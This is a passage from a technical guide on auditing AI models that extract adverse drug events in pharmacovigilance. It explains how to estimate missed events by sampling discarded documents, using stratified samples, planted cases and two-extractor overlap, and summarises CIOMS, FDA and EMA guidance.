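To show a capture rate of at least 95%, an audit has to rule out more than about 53 missed events among the 100,000 documents. This requires reviewing about 5,700 documents and finding no event in any of them. Showing a rate of at least 99% requires nearly 30,000 such documents.

The elusion rate means little without the number of events found. If the system had found only 100 events instead of 1,000, the capture rate could be as low as 33%, even with the same clean sample of 1,500. The team also has to confirm that the found events are real, because counting false alarms would make the capture rate look higher than it is.

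Under the illustrative figures, reading the whole pile would not be worthwhile even in the worst case of 200 missed events in 100,000 documents. Each reading would take 1 unit of effort and prevent an average of 0.2 units of harm. But the 200 missed events would together cause 20,000 units of harm, so it is well worth reading a sample that reveals them and making the improvements that follow.

The pile must also include the documents that a filter removed before they reached the model. The team can find these documents in the processing log.

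Sampling only whole discarded documents can miss omissions. If the model records the liver result but drops the husband's remark, the note counts as having an event and stays out of the discard pile. The team therefore also needs to sample sentences that the model did not quote from the documents it processed. Readers should see each sentence within its full note, for the same reason that reviewers of flags should.

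### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A random sample of discards contains very few events for anyone to learn from. A stratified sample divides the pile into groups, called strata, and reads more of the ones where misses are likelier. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 discarded documents scored just below the threshold and contain 80 missed events, while the other 90,000 contain 18. The same 1,500 readings would then be divided as follows:

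| | Just below the threshold | All other discards |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Missed events | 80 | 18 |
| Readings in a random sample | 150 | 1,350 |
| Events expected in a random sample | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Readings in a stratified sample | 1,000 | 500 |
| Events expected in a stratified sample | 8 | 0.1 |

The stratified sample finds about five times as many events, which helps a team decide whether to lower its threshold. But the team has to scale up each group's count separately. Eight events in 1,000 documents near the threshold imply 80 missed events in that group. Dividing eight by all 1,500 documents read and applying that rate to the whole collection would wrongly give 533.

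This approach gives weaker evidence about the low-scoring documents. If all 500 readings from that group find no missed events, the group could still contain about 540. The model would have missed these events confidently, so their scores would not be near the threshold. A stratified audit is therefore useful for adjusting the threshold but provides poor evidence that the total number of missed events is low. A team that needs both should keep a large random sample and add readings near the threshold.

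### Planting cases with known answers

A team can also plant documents with known events in the incoming stream and check whether the events are found. Because a planted document goes through the whole process, it tests the filters, scanning, model and queue as well as the reviewers. Giving reviewers old cases tests only whether they recognise an event they are shown.

The doctor's note would make a good planted case because it is short enough for a length filter to remove. Other versions could put "?drug" at the end of a long letter, or leave the husband's remark as the only sign of harm. The team knows what each planted document contains, so nobody has to search for the events afterwards. The team can also plant 59 examples of a wording that appears in real mail only a few times a year.

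The result applies only to the kinds of cases that were planted. People tend to write examples of problems they already know about, so a perfect score may show only that the developers fixed those problems. Real notes that an earlier audit found among the discards make better test cases, with names and dates changed. Every planted case needs a hidden mark so the team can remove it before it reaches a regulator or the safety database, where it would be a false report.

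### Estimating the total from two extractors

When two extractors work on the same documents, you can estimate how many events both missed from the overlap between the events they found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Suppose extractor A finds 90 real events and extractor B finds 80, of which 75 are the same. A found 75 of B's 80 events, or 93.75%. If A finds the same share of all events, the total is 90/0.9375, or

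90 × 80 / 75 = 96

Together, the extractors found 90 + 80 − 75 = 95 different events, so the estimate implies that both missed only one.

This estimate assumes that B's finds are a fair sample of all the events, including the difficult ones. If the documents also contain 20 events described too vaguely for either extractor to recognise, the counts of 90, 80 and 75 and the estimate of 96 stay the same, but the true total is 116. A has then found 78% of the events instead of 94%. Two language models with similar training are likely to miss the same events, as the three models in Ma and colleagues' study appeared to do, so the number of missed events estimated from two such models is best treated as a minimum.

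False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If five of B's 80 events were not real and A did not report them, the correct calculation would be 90 × 75 / 75 = 90. Someone therefore has to check the events that only one extractor found.

A careful person makes a better second extractor than another model, because a person is less likely to make mistakes on the same passages as the main model. CIOMS mentions the cheaper option of running an independent model alongside the main one, either once or continuously. Any event that only the second model finds is a possible omission by the main one. However, high agreement between the models does not show that few events are missing, since both may miss the same ones.

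### Errors in the labels and in the audit

All these methods depend on people recognising an event when they read it. Suppose a model misses eight of 200 labelled events, a miss rate of 4%. If the annotators and the model both overlooked ten other vague remarks that described real events, the true miss rate is 18 of 210, or 8.6%.

Correcting the labels can make this worse if teams recheck only the cases where the model and the labels disagree, as they often do. If three of the eight misses turn out not to be events, the reported miss rate falls to 5 of 197, or 2.5%. The true rate is 15 of 207, or 7.2%, because the recheck skips the ten events that both the model and the annotators missed. A fair correction also includes rereading a random sample of passages that both left unmarked.

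CIOMS recommends written labelling guidelines, several assessors for at least part of the material, and annotators who do not know what the model answered. It also accepts that a team may have to drop labels made under outdated rules. For example, if an earlier project excluded events with an uncertain cause, the liver result would be labelled "no event", and a model that found it would be marked wrong.

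Readers who audit discarded documents will overlook some events too, and a team can estimate how many by adding known events to the audit sample. If readers find 30 of 40 added events, they probably miss about a quarter of the real ones. The upper bound for a clean sample of 1,500 then rises from 200 missed events to 267, and the lower bound on the capture rate falls from 83% to 79%.

### Drift and model updates

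An audit's results apply to one model reading one stream of documents, and that stream changes when a company launches a drug, redesigns a form or starts a patient support programme. CIOMS notes that reporting habits also vary over time and between organisations, and asks for continued monitoring at a frequency that depends on the risk.

Weekly counts of extracted events can give an early warning between audits. If 30% of patients' emails normally produce an event, a week with 400 emails should produce about 120, and chance alone would seldom move that number by more than 18. A fall to 80 after a new email form goes live should be investigated immediately. Patients may have fewer problems, or the form may be putting their answers where the model does not read them. Each source should be counted separately, because a sharp drop in a small one will barely change the total.

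An update to the model can cause new omissions even if it reduces the total. Suppose the old version missed ten of 200 test events and the new one misses eight. The new version may have caught eight of the ten events that the old one missed, but missed six that the old one caught. Those six are worth reading individually, since they may share a wording that is common in real documents.

CIOMS suggests keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and rerunning them after every change. It also recommends directing human checks at whatever has changed. A team can run the old and new versions on the same week of documents and read those that only the new version discards. The earlier audit of discarded documents did not cover these, because the old version kept them.

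For planned changes, CIOMS points to a scheme that the American, Canadian and British regulators developed for medical devices with machine-learning software. The developer describes the intended changes in advance, explains how it will validate them, and assesses their benefits and risks. CIOMS thinks the same approach might work in pharmacovigilance. It would be especially useful for a company that rents its model, since the supplier may replace a version on its own schedule. In Use Case A, the model was locked and each new version was tested before release, which avoided this problem.

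### After the audit finds a miss

The team has to process a missed event found in an audit sample like any other case, and quickly, because the time limit for reporting it may already have started. The team should then search older documents for similar wording, since one miss in a sample of 1,500 represents about 67 in the whole pile.

CIOMS gives an example of a stronger response but does not require it. If a model that identifies serious cases has missed some of the criteria for seriousness, people could review every case it classed as non-serious until the company has understood and fixed the problem. The equivalent for missed events would be to read every document from the affected source that the model classed as having no event.

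Such a review can be large, so it makes sense to decide in advance what will trigger it and who will do it. CIOMS also lists retraining on difficult examples and, if nothing else works at a reasonable cost, taking the system out of use. It also says the company's business continuity plan should cover AI components, which for an extraction model means having enough trained people to read the documents without it.

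### Guidance and binding rules

Much of this advice comes from texts that have no legal force. One is the CIOMS Working Group XIV report on AI in pharmacovigilance, which came out on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page. In *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, Durand (2025), of the European Medicines Agency, describes it as a broad framework of best practices, not a detailed technical guide. Regulators helped write it, but its views do not commit their agencies. Under its guidance, companies should set their own acceptable performance levels in advance.

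FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) provides a framework for judging whether an AI model is credible enough for its purpose. It covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It was still a draft in mid-2026, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page describes its contents as recommendations.

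The first step in the framework is to define the question the model will help answer and the context in which people will use it. The next is to assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. In Use Case A, people checked every output, so the model had limited influence. A model that discards documents nobody else will read has far more influence, and by this reasoning it needs much stronger evidence, even if the two models are identical. The last step is to decide whether the model is adequate for that use. According to the trade summary *New FDA-Guidance for Industry draft on AI*, the draft also calls for regular performance checks after launch and a record of any changes that could affect the output.

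On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence throughout a drug's life (FDA, 2026). The principles are not binding, but Al-Faruque (2026) writes that companies "should consider" them, including a risk-based approach that covers the product's whole life.

The existing rules on reporting adverse events are binding whether a person or a model reads the document, and CIOMS says the same about pharmacovigilance systems in general. A company can therefore follow all AI guidance and still break the law by missing a 15-day report. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but CIOMS expects that deciding which of the Act's risk categories covers a particular system will take a case-by-case assessment, with legal advice where needed.

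The guidance is least definite about when people can stop checking everything. CIOMS allows a company to start with extensive human review and reduce it gradually as evidence accumulates, if the company has set the indicators in advance and experts examine samples of the output. Bryant (2026), in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, suggests that companies might read this as permission to cut back after 12 months of reliable results, perhaps to checking only low-confidence extractions. Bryant, a manager at the software supplier ArisGlobal, adds that nobody has formalised such a rule and that regulators would have to accept it.

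A year of good results is weak evidence that a model misses few events if nobody has read the documents it discarded. Checking only low-confidence extractions would leave out every event the model never extracted. If a system discards 100,000 documents a year and finds 1,000 events, reviewers would need to read 5,700 discarded documents (475 a month) without finding a missed event to show a 95% capture rate. If the company replaces the model partway through the year, the count starts again from zero for the new version.
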